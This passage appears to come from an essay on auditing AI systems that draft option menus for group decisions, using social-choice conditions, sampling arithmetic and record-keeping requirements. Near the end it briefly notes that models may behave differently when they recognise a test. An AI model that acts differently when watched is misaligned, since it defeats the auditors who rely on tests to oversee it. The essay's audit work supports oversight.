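The hardest test is to look for an option that people would have preferred to the system's choice. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an AI system as a voting rule. The system receives a request and the stated preferences of everyone affected, and it returns a result. Researchers can then count how often the system violates the conditions that social choice theorists use for voting rules.

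Researchers already count how often ordinary voting rules violate given conditions. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) found that a neural network trained to satisfy many such conditions violated them less often, on average, than any established rule in the comparison. Counting violations is straightforward when the list of options is fixed, but harder when an AI system could return countless different texts.

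This doesn't matter for some conditions, such as participation, which requires that nobody get a worse result by stating their preferences. An auditor can run the system with and without one person's input and count how often that person would have preferred the result without it. Anonymity is also easy to check, but Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system that ignores everyone satisfies it.

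Other conditions require an alternative to compare with the result. Unanimity, for instance, forbids the system to choose one option if everyone prefers another that it could have chosen. Bachmann and colleagues suggest three sources of alternatives:

- More samples from the system. They warn that this requires a very good understanding of what the system could produce, because a sampler may miss better options even when these are fairly common.
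- Suggestions from the people affected, who could also propose ways of sampling.
- The result the system gives when it receives nobody's preferences. If people like this one better, their input has made things worse.

The last of these takes only one extra run, but it can't reveal an option that the model never writes. To find such options, a town could collect proposals from people before residents see the AI system's menu, and later hold a majority vote between each proposal and the winner.

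If everyone prefers an outside proposal, the system has missed a better option. If only a majority does, the cause may be a majority cycle, in which a majority prefers some other proposal no matter which one wins. Bachmann and colleagues haven't tested these measures on a real system, and they note that in practice another model may have to judge which result each person would prefer.

### How many drafts are enough?

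If a model expresses a view in a share p of its drafts, the chance of not seeing it in n independent drafts is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

| How often the model writes the view | Drafts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Never | No number is enough |

The auditor also has to recognise the view when it appears. Suppose a view appears in 1% of drafts. If software screens the drafts and misses half of those that express the view, the auditor needs 598 drafts instead of 299 for a 95% chance of detecting it. Even with software that misses none, auditing 100 topics at the 1% level takes 29,900 drafts.

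If an auditor reads 299 drafts and doesn't find the view, that is good evidence that the model writes it less than 1% of the time, but it doesn't show that the model never writes it. The same calculation works for outside options. If an auditor picks 59 of the residents' proposals at random and the system's choice beats them all, probably fewer than 5% of such proposals would have beaten it.

An auditor who doesn't know which views to look for can still estimate how much is missing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of draws to estimate the probability that the next draw will be new. If 300 drafts each express one idea and 12 of the ideas appear only once, the next draft has about a 4% chance of containing a new idea. Counting paraphrases as separate ideas makes this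 figure too high. The estimate also covers only what the same model would write under the same settings, so it can fall to zero while a popular view is still missing.

### When the system is still being trained

Every round of training changes the system, so an audit applies only to the version tested. *Rules Before Oracles* makes a similar point about software that learns to rank arguments. The software changes whenever its developers retrain it or update its data, and then nobody can recover how it behaved a month earlier. Auditors therefore need frozen copies of each version. They should compare each one with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous version, because small changes can add up over many rounds.

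Auditors may also use a language model to read the drafts, and that model may have the same gaps as the one it checks. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) shows how an automated audit can miss a shared mistake. In one case, several AI agents discussed a brain scan, and two outvoted a third that had the right answer. The audit flagged that a correct minority view had been suppressed. In another case, the agents agreed on a wrong answer, and the audit didn't flag it because no agent had given the right one. Similarly, an audit that looks for suppressed policy options in a system's own drafts would miss an option that appears in none of them.

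Developers might also use the audit's score to train the system or choose its menus. In the study of expert questions, picking the best of GPT-4o's 100 lists cut the average score from 0.82 to 0.44. Once a developer selects menus this way, a good score is weaker evidence that a menu is fair, because it may partly reflect quirks of the embeddings. The auditor would then need a different measure, or outside options that the developer hasn't seen.

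Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an audit's results may not match their ordinary behaviour.

### What records would an auditor need?

For systems that choose which arguments voters read, *Rules Before Oracles* requires that an auditor be able to rebuild any past list exactly, including the set of arguments available at the time. Otherwise, an audit can establish how people voted but not which arguments they saw.

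The study also argues that an AI mediator whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct is unsuitable for binding decisions however well it performs, just as an accurate vote count would be unacceptable if nobody could check it. It proposes instead a published formula that scores each argument by its endorsements and by the endorsements of the arguments it supports or rebuts. In simulations, the share of available reasons covered by lists chosen with this formula was only about 3.5 percentage points below the study's upper limit for any method. This is a strong case for using a simple formula to select from what people have already written. But the formula can't write a new compromise, so a group that wants one still needs a person or a model to draft it, and records of how they did so.

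For an AI system that writes the menu, those records would include:

- the exact version of the model, with its instructions and settings
- what participants wrote, in the order in which the model received it
- every draft, including the discarded ones, with the score or reason that led to each decision
- the predicted preferences, alongside people's real ballots where they exist
- the menu as each person saw it, with the wording and order
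- the voting rule and the ballots
- for a model in training, a copy from each round and the comparisons that developers used to update it

Developers don't usually log discarded drafts, although the drafts take up very little space. Sixteen drafts as long as the Habermas Machine's statements come to roughly 2,000 words, and a million such sets would fit in about 12 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage, because the records link people to their political opinions. Developers may also refuse to release copies of their models. An independent body could hold both the records and the model copies and run the tests itself.

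These records can't include an option that the model never drafted, so the auditor also needs dated proposals that people outside the system wrote before they saw the menu.
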